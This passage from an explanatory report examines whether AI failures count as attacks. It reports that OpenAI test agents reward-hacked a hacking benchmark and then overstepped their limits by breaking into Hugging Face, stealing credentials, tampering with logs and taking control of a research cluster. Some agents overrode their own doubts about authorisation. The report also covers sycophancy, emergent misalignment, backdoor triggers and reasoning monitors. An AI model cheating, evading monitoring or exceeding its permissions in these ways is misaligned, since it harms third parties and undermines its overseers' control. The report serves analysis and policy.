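Hugging Face and OpenAI first concluded that the agents wanted to steal the answers. According to OpenAI's August account, however, most of the agents already had the right flag because they had found a way to cheat. Some had read about the public version of ExploitGym, which also checks whether an agent found the flag by exploiting the intended weakness. They shared this on the message board, and many agents kept attacking because their answers seemed likely to fail that check. OpenAI's own version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

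Outside investigators reached a similar conclusion. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices by two staff members of METR, which tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the findings, wrote that the agents had a cheat for every ExploitGym task within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it, and also tried to tamper with logs.

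About 1,200 agents, each in its own test environment, used the message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). California's attorney general says about 700 agents took part in the attack.

Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward in a way its developers did not intend. OpenAI found that attempts to find hidden files and test the limits of the system had become more common during a training run used to develop the research model, and that the training had rewarded some of this behaviour. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models and found that all of them tried to cheat on its hacking tests, in 8% to 14% of runs. In about half of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating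 runs, the model attacked a system other than its assigned target.

OpenAI also had several warnings that it missed or failed to act on, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). One OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was. They cleared the message board as a side effect of repairs, and the tests resumed.

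OpenAI has software that monitors the reasoning its models write out before they act, but it was not running that software on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, since OpenAI improved the monitors after studying the incident.

The outside investigation does not show how well OpenAI contained its agents overall. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July. This excluded the warnings in May and June and the week after 13 July, when agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. For those periods, the public depends mainly on OpenAI's account.

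### Hacking or malfunction

An earlier break-in at OpenAI is much easier to classify. It was a security breach by any definition, because a person deliberately went after secrets. In early 2023, a hacker entered the company's internal messaging system and copied details about its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. OpenAI told its staff that April but did not tell the public or the FBI. It believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and no customer data had been stolen. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024.

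Hugging Face was hacked from outside in July 2026. OpenAI's models entered its systems without permission, stole credentials and read private data. The models behaved harmfully without anyone having poisoned them or broken into OpenAI to misdirect them, which makes this a failure of reliable behaviour. OpenAI's test environment also failed to contain them. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, OpenAI concluded that the failure was as much one of alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend) as of security.

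These two classifications are compatible only if an attack can be deliberate without any human intending it. Lin and colleagues define an adversary as a person or group that intends harm, and nobody is known to have chosen Hugging Face as a target. The SANS Internet Storm Center points out in *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* that the agents had a narrow goal and that nobody had told them to pursue it by attacking others.

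There are also practical reasons to count only humans as attackers. Arrest and retaliation can deter people and governments, but not models. Preventing a repeat depends on better training, monitoring and containment, as with other malfunctions. And if the agents count as the attackers, OpenAI can present itself as a fellow victim, even though only it was in a position to prevent the attack.

Unlike noise, however, OpenAI's agents adapted to the defences they met, as Eve did to Alice's checksum. They searched for weaknesses, tried another route when one failed, encrypted their commands and removed traces. Banerjee and Aarne also list AI agents with unintended goals among possible attackers.

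The agents' written reasoning strengthens this case. One agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but cited the goal of finding a solution as a reason to continue. Another hesitated until a different agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. Some refused to take part. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of what caused a model's actions, and OpenAI selected the excerpts, but they do show that the agents were at least sometimes able to recognise the limits of their task.

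For a defender, the second argument is more convincing. Before 21 July, Hugging Face closed the flaws, replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. It would have needed to do all of this whether or not a human had intended the attack. Knowing the source would still have helped, because Hugging Face could have asked OpenAI to stop the test.

The human's intention matters more for deciding whom to blame. It therefore makes sense to call the event an attack on Hugging Face, because of what happened to its systems, and also a failure of reliable behaviour at OpenAI, because that describes why its agents did it. People also disagree about the role of intent in cases without an intrusion, but here the damage to another company makes both labels hard to avoid.

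### The lawsuits

Schneier asked why the authorities had not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compared the case to the Morris worm, a program that a graduate student released in 1988 and that spread much further than the student said he had planned. An appeals court upheld the student's conviction because he had meant to enter other people's computers, even if he had not meant to damage them. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have intended even the entry, which weakens the comparison. A commenter on Schneier's post thought the company's conduct looked more like recklessness.

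On 29 September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) filed what seems to be the first lawsuit over the incident. The suit, brought under California law, accuses OpenAI of knowingly accessing Hugging Face's computers without permission. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that LASST relies on a state law, in force since January, that stops a developer or user of AI from arguing in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". LASST still has to prove its case, including that OpenAI acted knowingly.

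LASST was not a victim of the hack. Its founder said he acted after Hugging Face indicated it would not take legal action. LASST claims a right to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, but that law generally requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property, so the court may never decide who did the hacking. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

State governments don't face the same obstacle. In August, Iowa's attorney general announced that 15 states were demanding answers from OpenAI (*Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026), and Alabama's attorney general (2026) later issued a subpoena. Florida has sued OpenAI, asking a court to bar it from developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*.

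California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about the safety of its testing. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him as calling the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth and speed ahead of safety. This theory concerns how OpenAI ran its tests, so it doesn't depend on proving that anyone wanted to hack Hugging Face. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified.

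OpenAI had told Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint says OpenAI had made only 27 of these incidents public, according to NBC News reporting relayed in SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*.

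The state wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the size of the penalty depends on what counts as a violation:

> 80 incidents × $2,500 = $200,000
>
> 17,600 actions × $2,500 = $44 million

Even the larger sum would be small for OpenAI. The state is also asking for court orders on how the company behaves, which could affect it much more by changing how it tests its most capable models. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

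## When a model goes wrong without an attacker

Most failures of reliable behaviour involve no break-in. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and it began flattering users. Researchers call this sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as a model pursuing people's approval instead of giving them better answers. Some of the flattery was dangerous. When a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, ChatGPT replied, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew", according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

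As far as anyone knows, nobody had poisoned the data or broken into OpenAI's systems. The company published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback from users, who then numbered 500 million a week. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, found this explanation "relatively thin". He preferred the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which he compared to the report engineers write after an outage.

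### How the reward changed

OpenAI used several reward signals to score GPT-4o's answers during reinforcement learning. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose training combines two scores, and s is the share of the weight given to users' ratings:

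> reward = (1 − s) × primary score + s × user score

A frank answer gets 0.8 from the primary signal but 0.4 from users, who don't enjoy the criticism. A flattering answer gets 0.5 from the primary signal and 0.8 from users.

| Weight on users' ratings | Reward for the frank answer | Reward for the flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Once users' ratings count for more than about 43%, training favours flattery, even though every user rated the answers honestly. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI did not publish the real ones. OpenAI also listed other possible contributors, including changes to ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and to the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

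Banerjee and Aarne warned that a group of users could poison this kind of signal by giving bad answers a thumbs-up. The resulting model might look just like the flattering GPT-4o, but GPT-4o's ratings came from ordinary users, and OpenAI's mistake was to give those ratings too much influence.

### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI tested the update on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, general conversation and other subjects, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. The company then tried the model with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. It judged these trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but the new reward signal had trained the model to win much the same kind of approval, so good ratings were to be expected.

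The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, so they were poorly suited to finding a problem that affected people who meant no harm. Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the model's good scores over a few people's impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

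OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with each conversation. This reduced the problem quickly because it required no training. On Monday, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

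The repair was simple because OpenAI had an older version it trusted and nobody was trying to block the repair. After an intrusion, restoring the old model might not be enough, since an intruder who still had access could change it again.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the measurements look good. Its explanation of the cause is less certain than its timeline, because the company called the explanation an "early assessment" and published no experiment that removed one change at a time to see which mattered.

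### Tay and Grok

Other chatbots have suddenly begun producing offensive or bizarre answers for different reasons. Microsoft designed Tay to entertain people aged 18 to 24, but Twitter users corrupted it in 2016. BBC's *Tay* reports that the chatbot quickly began making racist statements and denying the Holocaust.

Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" and accepted full responsibility for failing to foresee it. He did not explain how the attack worked. According to PCWorld, many people believed that users told Tay to "repeat after me" and that Tay added the repeated phrases to its vocabulary.

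That last detail affects how to classify the case. If Tay only repeated what people told it to say, they abused a feature without changing what the model had learned, but if it later used the same ideas with other people, they had poisoned it. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* supports poisoning, reporting that Tay began by parroting remarks and ended up generating its own. Without technical details from Microsoft, it is hard to know how much of the damage came from each.

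On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, repeatedly brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes one such question, which was about a baseball player's statistics.

xAI's explanation was that, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, somebody had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company told the public that the change had bypassed its normal review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). Editing a system prompt doesn't alter a model's weights, so xAI could fix the problem by reversing the edit.

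SpaceDaily reported that Grok told a user xAI had instructed it to address the subject. A chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour is usually weak evidence, but a model can read its system prompt, and xAI confirmed that the prompt contained such an instruction. The company disputed only that it had approved the instruction.

| Case | What changed | Who caused the change | How the company stopped it |
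|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2025 | The weights, through a new mix of rewards | OpenAI, in a planned update | Changed the system prompt, then restored the old version |
| Tay, 2016 | Its replies, and probably what it had learned | Users who provoked it on purpose | Took it offline |
| Grok, 2025 | The system prompt | Somebody without approval, according to xAI | Reversed the change |

A user who sees only the answers can't tell these causes apart, but the company has to, because each calls for a different precaution. More tests before release might have caught the flattery, but they would not have caught the change to Grok, which somebody made while the chatbot was already in use. xAI promised extra checks on prompt changes and a 24-hour monitoring team. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, as IT-Online reported. This helps outsiders review official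 changes, but somebody who bypasses the official process could leave the published copy unchanged.

### Narrow training with broad effects

GPT-4o's flattery was related to the ratings that encouraged it, but training can also change a model's behaviour on subjects that the training data never mentions. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe this effect, which they first reported in February 2025 and named emergent misalignment, in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

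Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each example, a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw it didn't mention. As expected, the model learned to write insecure code, which it did more than 80% of the time on new tasks. It also began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told a bored user to look for expired medicines to take, suggested that a user unhappy with her husband hire a hitman, and wrote that AI should enslave humans.

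On a selected set of questions, the fine-tuned model gave such answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a newer model, and close to zero for weaker ones. These figures depend heavily on the questions. The main set had only eight, and the rate rose when the questions asked for answers in a format resembling the training examples. Another copy of GPT-4o judged the answers. Betley and colleagues caution that their tests may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice.

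The researchers also trained models on secure code, on examples of complying with harmful requests, and on the same insecure code but with the user openly asking for it, for example to teach a security class. None of these models became broadly malicious in the same way. The third result is the most informative because only the apparent reason for writing the code had changed. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learns from the assistant's apparent intent as well as from the code, and that secretly giving people dangerous code looks malicious in a way that fulfilling a teacher's request does not.

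*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* offers a related explanation. Models can learn to misbehave only on the subject of the training data, but the paper found that misbehaving in general is a more stable and efficient solution. A rule such as "give bad advice" is simpler than the same rule with an exception for every subject but one. Surveyed experts had failed to predict the effect, so an ordinary developer could hardly be expected to predict it.

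### Poisoner or careless developer

An attacker could use emergent misalignment to get past a filter for hateful or violent text, because the filter would flag nothing in 6,000 programming examples. Betley and colleagues also made versions of the model that misbehaved only when the user's message contained a trigger.

However, the attacker would need a lot of control over the data. A later study that Betley and colleagues cite found that the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure, which would be 4,500 in a set of 6,000. The proportion of bad examples seems to matter here, unlike in Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiments. The method therefore suits an insider or a supplier who provides the whole fine-tuning set better than someone who posts a few web pages.

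A developer could cause the same effect by accident. Companies sometimes fine-tune a model on a narrow task to test security risks, and a team that wanted vulnerable code for such a test might train a model on examples much like these. The experiments suggest that the team could reduce the risk with little effort by stating the legitimate purpose in each request, mixing in enough good examples, or training the model on harmless examples afterwards, which reduced the effect in the later study. Most of the evidence comes from artificial data, so it is less clear how often ordinary human mistakes in a dataset would have this effect.

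Developers could also inherit the problem from another model. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers fine-tuned a GPT-4.1 model on the insecure code and then used it to generate sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. The second model could still become misaligned. A developer who inspected those numbers would see nothing wrong with them, and their supplier might not know of the problem either.

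Badly designed training tasks can have similar effects, though perhaps narrower ones. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst tasks it could find, many faulty or impossible to solve honestly. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, a blog post about the study, reports that the model learned to cheat on graded tasks. On tests unrelated to grading or hacking, it behaved no worse than the normal version, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But Anthropic could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible.

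The sign of a grader therefore worked much like a backdoor trigger, although nobody had planted one. Misbehavior that appears only under a certain condition does not prove that somebody attacked the model. An investigator would also need the training records to see where the examples came from and who approved them.

### What a million clean tests prove

Suppose a developer wants to know how often a model fails in ordinary use. The developer draws n inputs at random from the kind that users send, and the model passes every test. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is:

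> (1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this chance to 5%:

> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
>
> n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
>
> p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which is close when p is small. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which is 1% after 300 clean tests and 3 in a million after a million.

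That is a strong result for many products, but a very popular one could still fail many times. If 500 million people each had one conversation a week, a failure rate of 3 in a million would mean 1,500 bad conversations every week.

The calculation also assumes that the tester can recognise a failure. OpenAI could have collected millions more thumbs-up ratings without finding the flattery, because flattering answers were being rated as successes. The calculation applies only to the system and inputs the developer tested. Once somebody changed Grok's system prompt, earlier tests no longer applied to the chatbot people were using.

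Even a perfectly conducted random test can also miss a backdoor, as the accuracy tests did with BadNets. Suppose the trigger of a backdoor is a string of eight random lower-case letters. There are about 209 billion such strings:

> 26⁸ ≈ 209 billion

If the developer added a different eight-letter string to each of a million test inputs, the chance that one of them was the trigger would be about 1 in 209,000. The attacker knows the trigger and can use it every time. The limit of 3 in a million might be correct for ordinary inputs, but it would not apply to the attacker's inputs, because the attacker chose the trigger so that it would be absent from the tests.

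Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, make the same point about weaknesses that nobody planted. A fault that ordinary users would set off by accident once in a million times may be available to an attacker every time. They describe two different aims for the developer. Write L(x) for the harm the model does on input x:

> against accidents: make the average of L(x) over ordinary inputs as small as possible
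>
> against attacks: make the largest L(x) over all the inputs an attacker could use as small as possible

Developers can estimate the average by sampling, but to estimate the worst case they need somebody to search for it, such as a team of testers who know how the defences work and adapt their attacks to them. A search that finds nothing doesn't establish a limit like 3/n, because a better attacker might still succeed.

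A security researcher may regard a safeguard as broken after one successful attack, but it may still be worth keeping for users who aren't trying to get around it. For example, training a model to refuse harmful requests may stop most accidental harm even if a determined person can still jailbreak the model. Qi and colleagues therefore recommend measuring protection against accidental harm separately from protection against attackers.

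### Defining security by intent

Lin and colleagues define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. They define AI security as a system's ability to withstand intentional attacks. By these definitions, GPT-4o's flattery was a safety failure, and Tay was a security failure if its users meant to corrupt it.

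Qi and colleagues focus more on what needs protection. Safety work usually protects the outside world from the system, while security work protects the system from malicious people. Security and safety failures are often part of the same chain of events. If an attacker takes over a self-driving car and crashes it, the security failure leads to people being harmed.

Qi and colleagues argue that risk management must name both safety and security, because people who use one word for both may overlook one of them. In 2014, the US regulator of medical devices had to issue guidance telling manufacturers to consider cybersecurity, even though they already had to follow a risk-management framework. AI developers have shown a similar imbalance. Qi and colleagues searched a technical report on Meta's Llama 2 models and found the word "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never about AI security.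 Word counts are a crude measure, but the difference is large.

The distinction can also affect who pays for the harm. Qi and colleagues stress that US law is unsettled, but suggest that a company that installed no safeguards could be liable when its model fails. If the company followed good practice and a user deliberately bypassed the safeguards, a court might decide that the user's actions broke the causal link between the company and the harm. A company therefore has a reason to describe a failure as an attack, which matters when it is the only source for that description.

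Some researchers don't accept the division between safety and security. Qi and colleagues point out that Hendrycks and others (2021) treat many security problems as part of AI safety, while some security specialists treat safety as part of security. Adversarial robustness, a model's ability to cope with inputs designed to fool it, is the main point of dispute. Lin and colleagues assign it to security because it involves an opponent.

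There is a good argument for treating robustness to misleading inputs as a safety problem. A car that misreads a stop sign with a sticker on it is dangerous whether a saboteur or a child put the sticker there, and the car's maker has to design it without knowing their motives. Some methods that make a model more robust help with both malicious and non-malicious inputs.

But the methods can conflict. Lin and colleagues note that training a model heavily to resist attacks may make it less accurate or less fair on ordinary inputs. A developer who reports only one measure of safety could hide this loss. Which department is responsible for adversarial robustness matters little, as long as somebody tests the model on both ordinary inputs and inputs from an opponent who adapts.

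### When nobody knows the intent

A definition based on intent is hard to apply before anyone has found out what happened, and sometimes afterwards too. xAI did not say what happened to the staff involved in the change to Grok, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, and the company's statement gave no motive. An employee may have wanted to spread propaganda, or may have believed they were correcting a biased chatbot and skipped the review because they were in a hurry. Lin and colleagues count malicious insiders as adversaries, so the first employee would be an attacker, while the second would be harder to classify. Qi and colleagues describe security in terms of malicious "external" actors, which, read literally, would exclude both employees.

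Users would have seen the same answers in either case, and xAI would have needed the same protection, a system that prevents any one person from changing the prompt alone. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February. Two such incidents within three months are a better reason to doubt the company's controls than guesses about one employee's motives.

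For Grok, authorisation is a more practical test than intent. xAI could tell from its records that nobody had authorised the change, and so that it breached integrity, without knowing why somebody made it. The same test works less well for Tay, because Microsoft had invited the public to talk to it. Qi and colleagues describe Tay as a grey area in which people may feed a system hostile input out of curiosity or for fun. Some users may have wanted to damage Microsoft's product, and others just to see what it would say.

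A developer's approval of the training data doesn't rule out an attack in a case of emergent misalignment. The developer may approve a dataset of insecure code without knowing that its supplier intended to corrupt the model. Until the cause is known, it is sensible to treat the failure as a possible attack by saving the logs, checking who had access and keeping the suspect data. These steps lose the developer some time if the cause turns out to be a mistake, but an investigator who assumes a mistake at the start may lose the evidence of an attack.

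Governments sometimes use "security" in another sense. In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to emphasise risks such as the use of AI to develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks or commit fraud. "Security" here refers mainly to protecting the country and its people, whereas Lin and colleagues use it to mean protecting the AI system. A criminal could use an unaltered model to plan a fraud without compromising its data, weights or servers, but the case would still fall within the institute's work. The institute also studies failures that need no attacker, such as the cheating it found in hacking tests, so its new name is a poor guide to the difference between the two kinds of failure.

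## How the EU AI Act separates faults from attacks

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, addresses faults and attacks in separate paragraphs of Article 15, although a company may not know for weeks whether an attacker caused a failure. The article covers high-risk systems, a legal category that includes AI for hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement, as well as AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

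### Robustness and cybersecurity in Article 15

Paragraph 4 on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether these arise inside the system or in its surroundings. This applies even if nobody intended the fault. The paragraph mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this robustness.

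Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, requires systems to resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. The protection must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, so a successful attack does not by itself prove that the developer broke the law.

Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" more broadly than the Act does. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that their robustness work aims to prevent unwanted changes in a model's outputs, whether the cause is adversarial or not. Under Article 15, a sticker that makes a car misread a stop sign would be a cybersecurity issue if a saboteur put it there, and a robustness issue if a child did.

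Paragraph 5 also lists problems specific to AI. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to them.

| Term in Article 15 | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Manipulating the training data | Buying an expired domain and changing the images it serves |
| Model poisoning | Manipulating pre-trained components used in training | Publishing a checkpoint with a backdoor for others to fine-tune |
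| Adversarial examples or model evasion | Designing inputs that make the model err | Altering the surface of a stop sign |
| Confidentiality attacks | Not defined in the article | Getting a chatbot to repeat private training data |
| Model flaws | Not defined in the article | Possibly a weakness that nobody planted but an attacker can use |

"Model flaws" is the odd item in paragraph 5, because a flaw is not an attack. A flaw that nobody exploits seems to belong with the errors and faults in paragraph 4, so the most sensible reading is that paragraph 5 covers flaws an attacker could use.

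Article 15 uses "model poisoning" more narrowly than Microsoft does, to mean tampering with a component that a developer then trains further. Corrupting a model through its training examples counts as data poisoning. If an intruder edits the finished weights just before deployment, neither term applies, because no training follows. The general duty to resist outsiders still covers this attack, because the list of attacks is not exhaustive.

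Insiders are harder to classify. An employee who changes a system prompt without approval, as someone apparently did with Grok's, acts without authority but is not obviously a "third party". A court might have to decide whether the term covers insiders.

Paragraph 4 covers feedback loops as well as faults. Suppose a hiring system slightly favours graduates of one university, and the company later retrains it on data about the people hired. The new data will contain more of those graduates, so the preference may grow with each round. Developers of systems that keep learning must reduce this risk as far as possible. The loop can occur without an attacker, but an attacker could also exploit it, as Twitter users may have done with Tay. The developer would then have duties under both paragraph 4 and paragraph 5, which covers attacks.

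*Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, a report by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on the Act as first proposed, points out that the cybersecurity requirement applies to the whole system, not just the model. Safeguards around the model, such as checks on an agent's commands, can therefore help a developer comply.

### Protecting the most capable models

Article 55 covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. Their providers must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. They must also ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*). The duty applies whether the provider offers the model by itself or inside a product, according to the European Commission's *Recital 114*.

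The word "adequate" is imprecise. Until a formal European standard exists, providers can rely on a code of practice to show that they comply. The Commission released the code in July 2025, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as voluntary. Companies that don't sign it must still comply with Article 55 in some other way.

The security commitments in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) require signatories to state which attackers they intend to stop. At a minimum, these must include insiders and outside groups of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. This minimum is close to level 3 in RAND's report, which the Code cites as relevant guidance.

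Under the Code, signatories also keep a register of every device that holds unreleased weights, encrypt the weights, limit who can use them, check the backgrounds of staff with access, and check training data for signs of tampering. They can replace any of these measures with another that achieves the same aim.

Most of these measures protect confidentiality. The check for tampering is the only one aimed specifically at poisoning, which supports Banerjee and Aarne's complaint that integrity gets too little attention. Two exemptions point the same way:

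- A model is exempt from the security commitment if at least one model that anyone can download is more capable. A thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model, but an attacker could still do a lot of harm by planting a backdoor in it if many people use it.
- The commitment ends once the developer publishes the weights. There is then no secret left to protect, but users still need to know that the copy they download is genuine.

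Like Article 15, the Code separates safety from security. For example, removing data that might teach a model bad behaviour is a safety measure, while checking the same data for tampering is a security measure. But the Code's definition of insider threats doesn't follow this division. It includes accidental leaks, which involve no attacker, and hostile operations by AI models, including a model copying its own weights out of storage. Under the Code, an AI model can therefore be an attacker even if no human intended the attack.

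### Which duties apply now

In July 2026, the EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems through a set of amendments known as the Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amendments did not change the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), or the duties for general-purpose models.

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
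|---|---|---|
| Article 55, most capable general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Article 15, stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 15, high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Article 15 therefore binds nobody yet. Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it for the first year, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, seek access to models and order recalls. Models already on the market in August 2025 have another year, according to a Commission notice reposted in AICEP's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. No enforcement action under Article 55 appears to be public yet.

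### When developers must report stolen weights

Signatories of the Code must send the EU's AI Office a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. Such breaches include cyberattacks and the unauthorised copying of weights, even if nobody is hurt. The rule seems to cover the attack on Hugging Face, in which case the five days would run from when OpenAI learned that the agents were its own.

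California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, is narrower. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. The same condition applies to loss of control over a model. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or less if people are in imminent danger. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) adds that the reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

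The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* records that New York was still considering its own law, the RAISE Act, when California adopted SB 53. The bill that New York's legislature had passed in June 2025 covered theft of model weights more broadly than California's law. It counted a theft if there was clear evidence that the theft increased the risk of critical harm, even if that harm had not happened. New York later amended the act to follow California's law more closely, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the earlier bill is useful for comparison but is a poor guide to what developers will have to report.

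| | Is a theft of weights reportable if nobody is hurt? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if the breach is serious | 5 days |
| California's SB 53 | No | 15 days, or less in an emergency |
| New York's bill as passed in June 2025 | Yes, if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | 72 hours |

California's definition spares the state many minor reports. But a report that arrives only after an injury is a poor warning.

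Poisoned training data fits these definitions badly. SB 53 covers unauthorised modification of weights, which would include an intruder's edit that hurt somebody. If an outsider poisons web pages that the developer trains on, the developer's own authorised training changes the weights. The developer might then have to report any resulting harm under another part of the definition, but probably not as unauthorised modification.

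### A hospital model that misreads scans

Suppose that in 2029 a hospital downloads an open checkpoint for reading chest X-rays, fine-tunes it on 20,000 of its own scans, and uses it to look for tumours. Assume that the hospital is legally the system's provider and that the system is high-risk because it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

Doctors notice that the model misses 30% of the tumours on scans from a portable machine, compared with 5% on other scans. The portable machine prints a small white square in the corner of every image.

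Poor data could explain this. Suppose staff used the portable machine mainly for routine checks, so 980 of its 1,000 scans in the training set showed healthy lungs. Labelling a scan "healthy" whenever the square appeared would be correct for 98% of those scans, so the model may have learned to rely on the square.

An attacker could also have planted the same rule in the checkpoint. The square would make a convenient trigger if a common brand of machine prints it, because the attacker would not have to alter any scans later. Hu and colleagues' backdoor used a company's file paths in the same way.

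The hospital's duties depend on the cause. The steps in this table are one reasonable way to comply with the law, which does not specify them.

| | Poor data | Planted backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Main rules | Robustness, and the Act's quality criteria for training data | Cybersecurity, as "model poisoning" |
| Before use | Collect enough portable scans that show tumours, and test each machine separately | Check who published and signed the checkpoint, and look for tampering |
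| After the discovery | Retrain on better data | Stop using the checkpoint, keep it as evidence, and warn others who downloaded it |

The hospital could test whether the model relies on the square by covering it and running the scans again. If the share of missed tumours fell from 30% to about 5%, this would show that it does. The test would not identify the cause, because both explanations predict that result.

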